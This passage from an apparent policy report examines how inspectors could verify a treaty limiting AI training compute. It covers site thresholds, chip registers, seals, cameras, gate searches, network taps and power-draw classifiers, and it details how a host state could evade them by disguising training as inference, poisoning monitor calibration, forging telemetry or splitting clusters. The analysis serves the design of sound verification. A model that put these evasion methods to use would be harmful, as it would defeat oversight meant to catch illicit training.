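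The 42 minutes that the example site would need for 10^24 operations is close to the fastest that a campus of its size could manage. Real campuses are less uniform and less fully used. Microsoft's SAT14 site in San Antonio, for example, mixes two generations of Nvidia chips. Data centers typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, according to Epoch AI, and an owner may divide a data center among several users.

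### The limit on training decides which sites matter

Whether permanent inspectors at the biggest sites are enough depends on how large a run the agreement forbids. At the example site's efficiency, each megawatt supports about 10^24 useful operations in 29 days. The table shows the smallest site that could exceed a given limit in about a month. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find a site that size.

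| Limit on a run | Smallest site that matters | H100-equivalents | Finding such a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 MW | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 MW | 10,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 MW | 100,000 | Easy |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1 GW | 1 million | Easy |

An operator willing to wait ten months could use a site a tenth as large. Scher and colleagues also assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which would cut the sizes in the table by more than half.

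Posts at gigawatt campuses therefore suit a limit near 10^27. Under the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft, a site a thousand times smaller could break the rule in a month, and governments might not know it existed. Negotiators who want a low limit would have to extend monitoring to much smaller sites, or bring the chips from those sites together.

### Spreading a run over many sites

In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips exchange results almost constantly over fast links. Distributed training splits the data among separate clusters, which combine their results over slower connections. With newer algorithms, the clusters need to do this less often. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that such methods could allow frontier-scale training without a large data center.

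*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one company or government controls many clusters, from decentralized training, in which volunteers contribute computing. Distributed training is the greater worry when choosing sites for inspectors, because the company or government could keep every part of the run at sites without permanent inspectors. Kryś and colleagues call one such risk "compute structuring", which in practice means dividing the hardware so that each part stays below a regulatory threshold.

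### The MIRI draft's rule for small clusters

The MIRI draft limits any cluster outside a declared facility to 16 H100s. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because home internet connections are slower, so ordinary people would be unlikely to break the rule by accident.

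The original rule still left a gap. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10^24 operations in about a week if connecting them caused no slowdown. The clusters would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices. The draft forbids linking them, but the owner of one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a study of this problem that used a simulator to extrapolate from published experiments. In response, MIRI amended the draft so that a cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because it limits how large a model a cluster can train. The H20, for example, counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so the original rule would have let someone keep 107 of them together unregistered. The memory limit lowers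 that to 13, because each H20 has 96 gigabytes.

MIRI estimates that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the cheater to use five times as many clusters, which would bring the total to tens of thousands. Its conclusion that this closes the loophole seems too strong, since a government might well pay double, and the estimate extends to scales that nobody has tried. The number of clusters is the better argument, because each one needs technicians who might reveal the project. MIRI relies on the initial search for chips, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to catch such a network, and none of these requires resident inspectors.

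*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests other responses if a memory limit proves insufficient. Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, although a competent cheater might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for the operation directly. Governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, but that would make it harder and more intrusive to track chips.

### Fewer sites, fewer posts

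Even without distributed training, the 16-chip threshold would create far too many declared sites for each to have a resident team, so the MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to find its covered clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register of every chip's location, type and, where available, serial number. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters may have to move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. If there are still too many sites to monitor, the agreement's technical body can demand further consolidation.

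The draft doesn't set a target number of sites, but a rough calculation shows how much consolidation could reduce the number of inspection posts. About 18 million of the world's 32 million H100-equivalents were outside the 86 sites that Epoch covered in September. Permanently inspecting them would take about 1,800 more posts if they were all in data centers of 10,000 each, 180 at 100,000 per site, and only 18 at campuses the size of the example site. Some of these chips are probably at large sites already, so the number of posts needed before any consolidation is unknown.

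Eighteen such campuses would need 18 gigawatts, almost as much as all 99 sites on Epoch's list can draw today. Even at the current pace, the largest campuses take up to two years to build. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation might have to wait for new buildings. Until then, owners could keep the chips switched off in storage, and inspectors would only need to confirm that the chips stayed there.

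Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, so these five companies could declare most of the world's AI chips.

A host government might resist consolidation for military reasons. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI draft published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that concentrated assets are easier to strike. Its example is Iran, which agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal to keep its working enrichment centrifuges at two sites. Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025.

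Reliable chip counts at declared sites would also help expose hidden sites, because investigators could compare the counts with the number of chips factories had made. But an error of only 0.1 percent in an inventory of 32 million H100-equivalents would leave 32,000 unaccounted for. That is enough for 32 hidden sites that could each perform 10^24 operations in a month, and posting more resident inspectors at declared sites would not reveal them.

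### Where one site ends

After choosing a site, the parties have to agree on its boundary. Epoch usually treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A treaty that counted each building separately would let an operator avoid a 100-megawatt threshold by putting up two 60-megawatt buildings.

Whether Google's data centers around Columbus, Ohio, would get inspectors under a 1-gigawatt rule depends on what the rule counts. *Data Centers 2026*, a Data Center Richness newsletter article, cites an estimate that Google's several campuses there together exceed 1 gigawatt, of which about 500 megawatts serves AI. By that estimate, they would qualify if the rule combined the campuses and counted all their computing, but not if it counted only AI.

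The parties could adapt the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster and treat buildings as one site if they are close together or if fast links let their chips work together. They could then count the chips in all the buildings toward the size limit. Each fenced compound would still need its own portal, so a site spread over three campuses might need three gates and more inspectors than a single campus of the same size.

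Inspection boundaries are harder to draw in buildings with other tenants. SpaceXAI uses about 12,400 Nvidia chips in part of a shared building in Atlanta, and Epoch can't tell how much of the building's cooling serves them. Inspectors there could put their portal around the AI halls instead of the whole building and meter those halls' power separately. They would also need to control any door or cable between the halls and the other tenants' space. The MIRI draft says countries should avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, but Scher and colleagues concede that separating them might not be worth the trouble. A sensible compromise would be to keep AI chips apart from other computers in new halls and accept an inner boundary in old ones.

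Government computing in a neighboring building is harder to handle, because the host could refuse inspectors entry on national security grounds. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft agreement would let the inspecting agency vary its methods based on a cluster's sensitivity. Inspectors could watch the gate of a hall they couldn't enter, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, but they would learn only how many chips it held. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a closed hall drawing just 1 megawatt could break the agreement in a month. The safest rule would ban accelerators from any building that inspectors couldn't enter and require the host to move secret AI work to a separate site with its own verification rules.

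Inspectors should arrive while a site is still under construction. Large campuses open one building at a time, so waiting for the last one would leave the earlier ones unwatched. Epoch judged that three buildings at Zhangbei were operating by September 2025, while workers were still installing cooling equipment at three more. Before the racks arrive, inspectors can examine empty rooms and cable ducts without seeing anyone's code, then record the first chips as they come in. The portal at Votkinsk took almost 21 months to become fully operational, about as long as a large AI campus takes to build. An operator that planned for a portal from the start could therefore have it ready at about the same time as the computers.

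## Controlling the hardware that passes the gate

A record of what passes the gate is useful only if the inspectors know what was inside when they started watching. A new post therefore begins with a baseline, an agreed inventory of the site's accelerators and their positions. Wasil and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, list most of the tools for this work but do not specify the order of the steps or the paperwork. The table sets out one possible procedure. It borrows a rule from Votkinsk, where an inspector and a host escort signed the same report and each side kept a copy.

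| Step | What the inspectors record | Who signs | An unexplained discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the building against its plans | Rooms, doors, ducts, power feeds and cooling pipes, marked on the host's drawings | Team leader and escort | A room or power feed that the drawings omit |
| Count and identify the chips | Type, identifier and position of each accelerator | Team leader, escort and the operator's hardware manager | An empty slot, an unlisted chip, or one identifier in two places |
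| Seal racks or halls | Number, place and photograph of each seal, and the reason for each opening | Duty inspector and escort, at every opening | A broken or substituted seal with no repair order |
| Reduce the exits | Each remaining exit, how it is secured, and every time it opens | Team leader and escort | A door alarm without an emergency or advance notice |
| Inspect what enters and leaves | Identifier, time, destination and reason for each accelerator | Duty inspector, escort and the recipient | A chip at the gate that is not on the register, or a shipment that arrives short |

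Most discrepancies will be clerical, because an operator with 400,000 chips will mistype some positions and lose track of some repairs. The host should have a fixed time, perhaps three days, to explain each discrepancy before the inspectors report it to their governments. The agreement also needs a ceiling on the total number of unexplained chips. At the example site's speed, 400 chips could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in 29 days. Those 400 chips are only 0.1 percent of the inventory, so a violation could go unnoticed even if the records were accurate enough for most warehouses.

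### Checking the building

Inspectors start by walking through the site with the host's drawings. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite START I, whose parties exchanged site diagrams, and the IAEA's published guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect. At a data center, the inspectors would measure rooms, open every door, and trace power cables and cooling pipes to their ends, because a hidden hall would need power and cooling.

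Suppose each server at the example site holds eight accelerators and each rack holds eight servers. The site then has 50,000 servers in 6,250 racks, and 400 hidden accelerators would fill only six or seven racks. Those racks would fit in a storeroom, but they would draw a megawatt, which no ordinary storeroom needs. Tracing the cables is therefore a better test than looking for missing floor space. The drawings become unreliable when the operator remodels, so the host should report every alteration and the inspectors should recheck that part of the building.

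### Counting and identifying the chips

The operator's management software can probably list every accelerator within minutes, but the operator controls the software. Inspectors can treat the list as a declaration and check it by opening servers. If two inspectors need 15 minutes per server, ten pairs working eight hours a day would take about five months to open all 50,000.

Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample instead. A sample is least likely to detect missing chips if the host has emptied a few servers completely, since 400 missing chips would then affect only 50 servers. A random sample of 3,000 servers would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, and the ten pairs could check it in about ten working days. Sampling the listed servers cannot reveal chips that the operator left off the list, so inspectors depend on the building check and on measurements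 of electricity use to find those. At a new site, they can avoid much of this work by recording each chip as it arrives.

A serial number is easy to read but also easy to copy. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary. For example, a host could put a working chip's number on a broken chip and take the working one away.

Better identifiers require the chip to prove its identity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that Nvidia's H100 has secret cryptographic keys fused into it at manufacture. An inspector's device could send the chip a random number, have the chip sign it with its key, and check the signature against the manufacturer's records. Another option is a physical unclonable function, a circuit in which tiny manufacturing variations make each chip respond differently to the same signal. Ansari notes that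 this technique needs more research before a chip registry relies on it.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a capable state. Another device with a stolen key could answer the inspector's question in the chip's place. The host could also pass the question over the network to a chip in another city, so inspectors should disconnect a server before testing it.

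### Seals and cameras

Numbered seals like the IAEA's work best on things that should stay shut, such as a cabinet of switched-off chips, a spare-parts store or an unused door. Racks in use are harder to seal because technicians keep opening them. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers a day in one of Meta's clusters and 6.50 in another. At those rates, the example site would have between 117 and 325 server failures a day. Technicians could fix many of them remotely, but even if only a third required opening a rack, inspectors would spend all day replacing seals.

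For a working data center, it makes more sense to seal the secondary doors of each hall and monitor the racks with cameras. Individual seals could still protect the racks that technicians rarely touch.

Seals have other limits. A broken seal shows that someone had access but not what they did, and a seal proves little if the cabinet's back panel can be removed without breaking it. A skilled adversary might also make a duplicate, so inspectors photograph each seal when they attach it and later check the seal against the photograph. Baker and colleagues would enclose whole servers in tamper-proof boxes, but they list the boxes among the equipment that still has to be designed and manufactured.

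Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own cameras inside the halls than use the operator's. Joint ownership would be a reasonable compromise, with both sides approving the equipment and receiving the same recordings. Under the START rules published by the United States Department of State, both parties had to agree on each portal camera's fixed field of view. A host could use a similar rule to keep screens and sensitive hardware out of view. START's data-authentication devices would help inspectors detect substituted footage.

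If one camera can cover the fronts of 20 racks, the example site would need about 310 cameras for the fronts and another 310 for the backs. Nobody can watch 620 screens, so software would have to flag movement and match it to a repair order. The cameras would still miss the swap if a technician blocked their view with his body and replaced a good board with a similar-looking dead one. After a suspicious repair or a camera failure, inspectors should recheck the identifiers in the affected racks, which a resident team could do within an hour.

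### Power accounting

Power accounting compares the electricity a site uses with the amount its declared chips should use. At full load, the example site should draw 1,000 megawatts. If it draws 1,050, it may have 20,000 undeclared accelerators. If it draws much less, some of the declared chips may be idle, broken or gone.

The method is too coarse to use on a whole campus. An error of 1 percent in the meters or the estimate amounts to 10 megawatts, enough to run 4,000 accelerators, which could perform 10^24 operations in under three days. Inspectors would do better to meter each row of racks. A row of 40 racks would draw about 6.4 megawatts, and a hidden rack would add 2.5 percent, which good meters could detect if the inspectors knew how heavily the operator was using the declared chips.

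Chips draw less power when they have less to do, so the inspectors would need the operator's workload records or a test at an agreed load. Scher and Thiergart add that the calculation is difficult when a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers. A host could also run heaters in place of missing chips, or power a hidden room with a generator that bypasses the meters. Ansari found no published false-positive rates for the related task of detecting training from power use. For now, power accounting seems useful for deciding where to look, but a mismatch of a few percent would be poor grounds for accusing a state of cheating.

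### Reducing the exits

A large data center has loading docks, staff entrances, fire doors, roof hatches and often a construction gate. The INF Treaty limited exits at the missile plants, and a data center could similarly have one freight dock for all computer hardware and one entrance for people who work in the halls. Fire doors must open in an emergency, so they need seals and alarms instead of locks.

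The tightest boundary should run around the halls and the spare-parts store. Office workers and visitors could then pass through the outer fence without a search, provided they never entered a hall. The inspectors would still monitor the outer fence in case someone carried chips across the inner boundary during an emergency. After a fire alarm, when hundreds of people might leave at once, the inspectors should recheck a sample of the affected servers before relying on the inventory again.

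### How many chips cross the gate

An established data center moves accelerators in and out mainly to replace broken ones, whereas a missile plant's purpose was to ship missiles. Few operators publish replacement rates, so an estimate has to start from how often accelerators fail.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about a third of the interruptions, and faults in devices on the servers' internal data connections caused another 18 percent. With eight GPUs per server, about 3 percent of the GPUs would have a fault each year, or 5 percent if all the connection faults are included.

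Older hardware can fail much more often. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI, cites a study of 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. The GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years, and *GATE* puts the failure rate at about 30 percent a year. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports eight hardware failures in a year among 128 second-hand GPUs, or about 6 percent, which is much closer to Meta's range.

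Failure rates overstate how many replacement parts pass through the gate, because many failures need no new part. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) identifies ten GPU failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, a rate of about 13 percent a year. But for all ten, Nvidia recommended a reset, a reboot or a restart of the program. Meta's 3 percent rate could therefore be too high for replacements, and 30 percent is a pessimistic upper figure.

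The next table applies these rates to the example site. Each replacement brings one chip in and sends one out. At each crossing, a pair of inspectors unpacks the chip, tests its identifier and signs the record, which we assume takes ten minutes.

| Replaced each year | Basis | Replaced per day | Gate crossings per day | Inspector-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | GPU faults in Salpekar and colleagues | 33 | 66 | 22 |
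| 5% | The same, with connection faults | 55 | 110 | 37 |
| 30% | Titan, cited in *GATE* | 329 | 658 | 219 |

The middle rate means 20,000 replacements a year. A post could manage that, but the highest rate would take almost six times as much work. A designer should allow for a wide range of rates, since Kokolis and colleagues found that technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often in one of Meta's clusters as in the other, possibly because of different workloads.

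An expansion of 100,000 accelerators over six months would add about 550 a day to the site's deliveries, in eight or nine racks. At 15 minutes per server, a pair of inspectors would need two hours per rack, or about 34 inspector-hours a day in total. Inspectors at the factory could reduce this work by recording the chips and sealing the racks before shipment. The team at the gate would then check only the seals and a few servers.

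The number of GPUs leaving the site also depends on the size of the part being replaced. Kokolis and colleagues expected Nvidia's GB200 system to change the unit of repair from a server to a whole rack, which in the common version holds 72 GPUs. If the operator sent away a full rack for each of 55 faulty GPUs a day, almost 4,000 GPUs would leave daily, about 1 percent of the site's total. The agreement should therefore require technicians to take racks apart on site and send out only the faulty part.

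### Spares and broken chips

The MIRI draft treaty requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, approval before it starts, and a chance for inspectors to observe it. It also requires an updated register every 90 days. These rules suit large shipments, but an operator can't give two weeks' notice of which chips will fail. The inspectors could instead approve a weekly batch of spares in advance and keep it in a sealed store near the gate. At a 5 percent replacement rate, a batch would contain about 385 chips, almost enough to exceed the 10^24 limit in a month, so the store would need its own camera.

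Broken chips are a greater risk because the host has a legitimate reason to remove them. If 20,000 left each year and 2 percent still worked, the host would gain 400 usable accelerators. If all 20,000 worked, they could perform 10^24 operations in 14 hours. The MIRI draft counts a broken chip as functional until inspectors have overseen its destruction and a certificate has been issued. It also bans salvaging parts without permission.

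Destroying every faulty chip would be simple for inspectors, but operators would lose chips that could be repaired. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience, in which many hardware failures needed repair by the vendor. A repairable chip could travel in a sealed container to a monitored workshop, where other inspectors would confirm its arrival. It should stay on the register throughout, and the host should have to account for any chip that is neither returned nor certified as destroyed.

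### A missile needs a railcar, but a person can carry a chip

Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle shorter than 14 meters, but a plug-in H100 card is about 27 centimeters long and fits in a backpack. Inspectors at a data center therefore have to search people, bags, toolboxes and small parcels. They have to do this at both entry and exit, since a host could bring in dead boards to replace working ones.

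Suppose 500 people work in the halls each day and each leaves three times. Searching everyone each time they leave would mean 1,500 checks a day. If each check took two inspectors 30 seconds, the checks would take 25 inspector-hours, in addition to the 37 for replacement chips. Construction crews could multiply the number of checks.

The hardware traffic is comparable to the vehicle traffic at Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. At the example site, about 460 accelerators would cross the gate each week at the 3 percent rate and about 770 at 5 percent. But each crossing would take more work, because every accelerator needs an identity check. People leaving the halls would add 10,500 crossings a week.

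It helps the inspectors that a single stolen accelerator is almost useless for a large training run, whereas a single banned missile would have been a serious violation. A host that wanted 400 accelerators would have to smuggle repeatedly, risking discovery each time. If inspectors thoroughly searched one person in 20 at random and each smuggler carried one chip, the chance that all 400 trips would succeed would be about one in 800 million. If each smuggler carried ten in a backpack, 40 trips would be enough, and the chance would rise to 13 percent. The sensible rule is to ban large bags from the halls, scan every parcel and toolbox, and search people at random. The inspectors must choose whom to search, in a way the host cannot predict.

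These odds assume that every search would find a hidden chip. A host that found a reliable hiding place could use it 400 times. Catching one smuggler would not establish the motive, because an employee might steal an H100 to sell it, and one cost about $30,000 in 2025. Inspectors would need to look for a pattern, such as several thefts from the same hall or false repair records that hide the thefts.

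Trucks therefore deserve more attention than chips carried out in people's pockets. One truck could carry the six or seven racks that hold 400 accelerators, and it would have to get past only one inspection. Inspectors could adapt the vehicle rule from the missile plants by searching every vehicle large enough to carry dozens of chips and spending less time on loads that could hold only one or two.

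### What a perfect gate proves

If the baseline was correct and no chip could pass the gate unnoticed, the inspectors would have proof that every declared accelerator was still inside and that none was in use at a secret site.

How much an accurate chip count reveals about training depends on the compute limit. A smaller site with 40,000 of the same accelerators would need more than nine months to perform 10^27 operations, so the count would rule out a violation of a 10^27 limit over any shorter period. The example site could pass a limit of 10^24 in 42 minutes, so inspectors would need workload evidence to rule out a violation there.

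## Finding out what the chips are computing

Inspectors need evidence of what the chips are computing because even a perfect chip count can't rule out a short training run. David (in Somerville) argues that tools for gathering this evidence are also worth developing because they would let data centers switch back on if a treaty had paused training. David recommends Tom Milton's October 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours as an introduction.

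The field is still small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people as the first of its kind. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), over 100 people attended a broader meeting in May 2026 on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

Training leaves distinctive traces because it involves more operations than inference. In each training step, the model processes some data (the forward pass), then the chips work out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) and change it (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass. In a large run, the chips also have to share their proposed changes, usually after every step. An outsider might therefore recognize training from the rhythm of the electric current, or from traffic between groups of chips, without seeing the model or its data.

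### The operator's log

The simplest evidence of what the chips are computing is the operator's own record. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record every workload's chip-hours in a database, along with details such as the model and chip type. They want to shift computing away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, that research falls from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent.

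Dean and Larsen don't think the log alone is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. An error that size matters little for a shift from 66 percent to 20 percent. At the example site, however, 6 percent of a month's computing is about 6 × 10^25 operations, or 60 times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

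Inspectors who start from a log have to check that its entries are true and that it leaves nothing out. They can test an entry by repeating the work on a machine they trust. To find work that the operator left out, they need evidence that the operator does not control, such as readings from a tap on a data cable or a probe on a power cable.

### Tapping the data links

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps on the links between chips inside a server would show the most, but Baker and colleagues expect them to be very difficult to introduce. Taps between servers or racks would be easier to introduce but would show less. Encryption could hide the content of traffic between accelerators, but inspectors would still see its volume.

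The most detailed recent design covers only the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway device that would work as follows:

1. The device intercepts every packet of data that enters or leaves.
2. It changes the packet's timing and the spare fields in its header, where the host might otherwise hide a message.
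3. It computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ if even one bit were different.
4. The verifier receives the hash but not the data. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the verifier receives.
5. The host stores the data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the host has to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which compares it with the declared work.

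The verifier doesn't need to check every record. If one in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could develop a demonstration version in a few months. They designed it for a data center that answers customers' requests, where the outgoing traffic is mostly text. They assume that physical monitoring prevents anyone from running a cable around the device.

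That assumption is very important because the device would make it hard to get the results of a hidden training run out of the building, but would not detect the run directly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. It could leave over a single untapped link of 100 gigabits per second in under three minutes.

Taps inside the data center could catch the run itself, but they are less ready for use. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists several unsolved problems. Splitting light weakens it, so the signal may need amplification. Some links spread their data over several fibers. It is also unclear whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time. He suggests starting with a demonstration at a data center that does only inference.

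*Fides*, an open-source testbed for a tap that hashes packets, already provides software for that case. Its description also cites a status report from Amodo Design, a hardware firm that is prototyping taps and the equipment for repeating work. Of the 17 engineering projects the approach needs, Amodo counted four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

### Repeating samples of the work

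The verifier can check an entry in the log by rerunning part of the work. For inference, the host supplies the model, the customer's request and the answer. If a trusted machine produces the same answer from that model and request, the entry is probably true. An entry that disguised training as inference would be unlikely to match.

An exact match is hard to get because computers round off numbers as they add them, so the same sum done in a different order can give a slightly different result. Researchers have made inference repeatable by fixing the software and the order of operations. Training is harder to repeat because each step depends on all the earlier ones. The verifier would need a saved copy of the model from partway through the run, the training data used after that point, and enough computing power to repeat that part of the run.

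The trusted machine also has to satisfy both sides. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a separate evaluation facility that the verifier trusts to report accurately and the host trusts to reveal nothing else. It proposes repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring as safeguards, so the facility would need guarding too.

An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation took place as described without revealing its contents. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that, according to recent analyses, these proofs are promising but impractical for the largest models. They also point out that no technical method of verifying training exists yet, so current rules depend on what companies report about themselves. Even a perfect proof would cover only the computations that the host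 chose to declare.

Inference is easier to repeat than training, so some researchers would verify it first. Lui gives the example of *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development. The plan would begin with data centers that do only inference, and would verify training later. Its first stage would suit a treaty with a limit as low as 10^24, since the monitored chips would do no training.

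### Reading the power supply

Nvidia's chips already report their own power draw, temperature and similar measurements. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to recognize training from nine such readings, taken once a second without slowing the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, report that the classifier averaged 98 percent accuracy against 20 ways of disguising training, but only 43 percent against the hardest. They consider it a bigger problem that the operator's software delivers the readings, because a dishonest host could forge them or replay old ones.

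Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other states or tasks, including an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models new to it. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, because the chip spends much of the update waiting for memory and its power draw briefly dips.

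They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three but not from that one. It caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 percent for the fourth. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a run would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long.

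The classifier may do much worse on unfamiliar work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published versions on recordings of a different model running on the same type of chip. One version missed a disguised training run completely. The other caught it but also mistook ordinary inference for training whenever the model was reading a prompt.

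Kimpson's own method does not need examples of training. It learns what the permitted work looks like on the monitored chip and raises an alarm at anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

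This method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. If the recording omits something the chip is allowed to do, the alarm sounds almost constantly, and the inspectors know that something is wrong. But if the host secretly trains a model while the inspectors are setting the alarm threshold, the monitor can then miss hidden training. In one test, 90 seconds of training mixed into about 28 minutes of calibration data was enough to make it miss one kind of hidden training.

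Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles what a cheater might run. The recording should also cover several days, because in a smaller check, a monitor using a reference from about four minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same inference on other days.

Both experiments used a single chip. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and neither experiment tested a probe against an opponent who kept adjusting how the computation was disguised until the disguise worked. A government could buy the same probe and practice evading it in private. The results justify trials on whole racks, but they don't show that a probe would work against a capable state.

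Evidence for larger installations is weaker. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in the electricity use of an entire data center, but it uses simulated data because real measurements were not available.

### How much work a power meter can miss

A different approach is to ignore the pattern of the current and add up the energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could escape a perfect meter. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and the voltage, all of which the host controls. In words, their limit on the hidden work is:

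hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose a host declares 100 units of work, each of which could legitimately use between 0.8 and 1.2 joules. The verifier then has to accept any total up to 120 joules. If the host does the work as efficiently as possible, it uses 80 joules and has 40 left for hidden work. If hidden work uses 0.5 joules per unit, that is enough for 80 hidden units, provided the chips have time to do them.

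Using measurements on Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. The 116 percent figure is a theoretical ceiling, but a schedule designed to keep total energy the same could still hide at least 41 percent.

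The ceiling fell to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions. At the example site's useful speed, 5.9 percent would be about 2 × 10^24 operations a day, twice the limit in the MIRI draft. At that rate, it would take about 16 months to exceed a limit of 10^27. An energy total could therefore help enforce a high limit if the verifier can repeat the work, but it is of little use for a low one.

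### Slowing the links between groups of chips

The agreement could also make forbidden training impractical instead of trying to detect it, by allowing only slow links between small groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.

If many groups of chips train a 100-billion-parameter model together, and each group sends out two bytes per parameter after every step, each must send 200 gigabytes per step. That takes four seconds over a 400-gigabit link but almost three minutes over a 10-gigabit one. The slower link would hardly affect a chatbot's answer of 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, which needs only a few hundred kilobytes even with the formatting around each token.

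Traffic between the chips might also help identify what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart discuss rules that let data flow only from the chips holding a model's early layers to those holding its later ones, whereas training also has to send information backward. Enforcing such a rule would probably require custom network equipment. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about recognizing training by the number of chips involved, because a state that controls the whole site could divide a large job into smaller ones that look harmless.

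Even a limit that nobody can get around could let some reinforcement learning through. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and needs little communication, so neither bandwidth limits nor inference-only checks cleanly separate it from permitted work.

### What a person on site adds

A resident inspector can't tell by observing a rack whether it is training a model, because the same machines make much the same noise and heat when they are running a model to answer customers' questions. Resident inspectors help show what the chips are computing only if they make the instruments more trustworthy or the results easier to interpret.

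**Installing and guarding the instruments.** A visiting team could install probes and taps as well as residents could, and perhaps better if it brought specialists. But the instruments also have to be guarded, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably need to monitor a current probe continuously on site. Cameras and tamper sensors could do part of that job, but the host might attack them too, and somebody has to investigate when one fails.

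**Recording the permitted work.** The need for these recordings may be the best argument for resident inspectors. Under Kimpson's method, inspectors must spend several days making a new recording whenever the operator introduces a type of work that produces different probe readings. An AI company may change its models and software many times a year. If inspectors came only once a quarter, the company would have to postpone each change or face constant alarms until they arrived. Residents could begin the same day, which would benefit the host as much as the verifier. Inspectors would have much less work if one recording were valid for every chip of the same type, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

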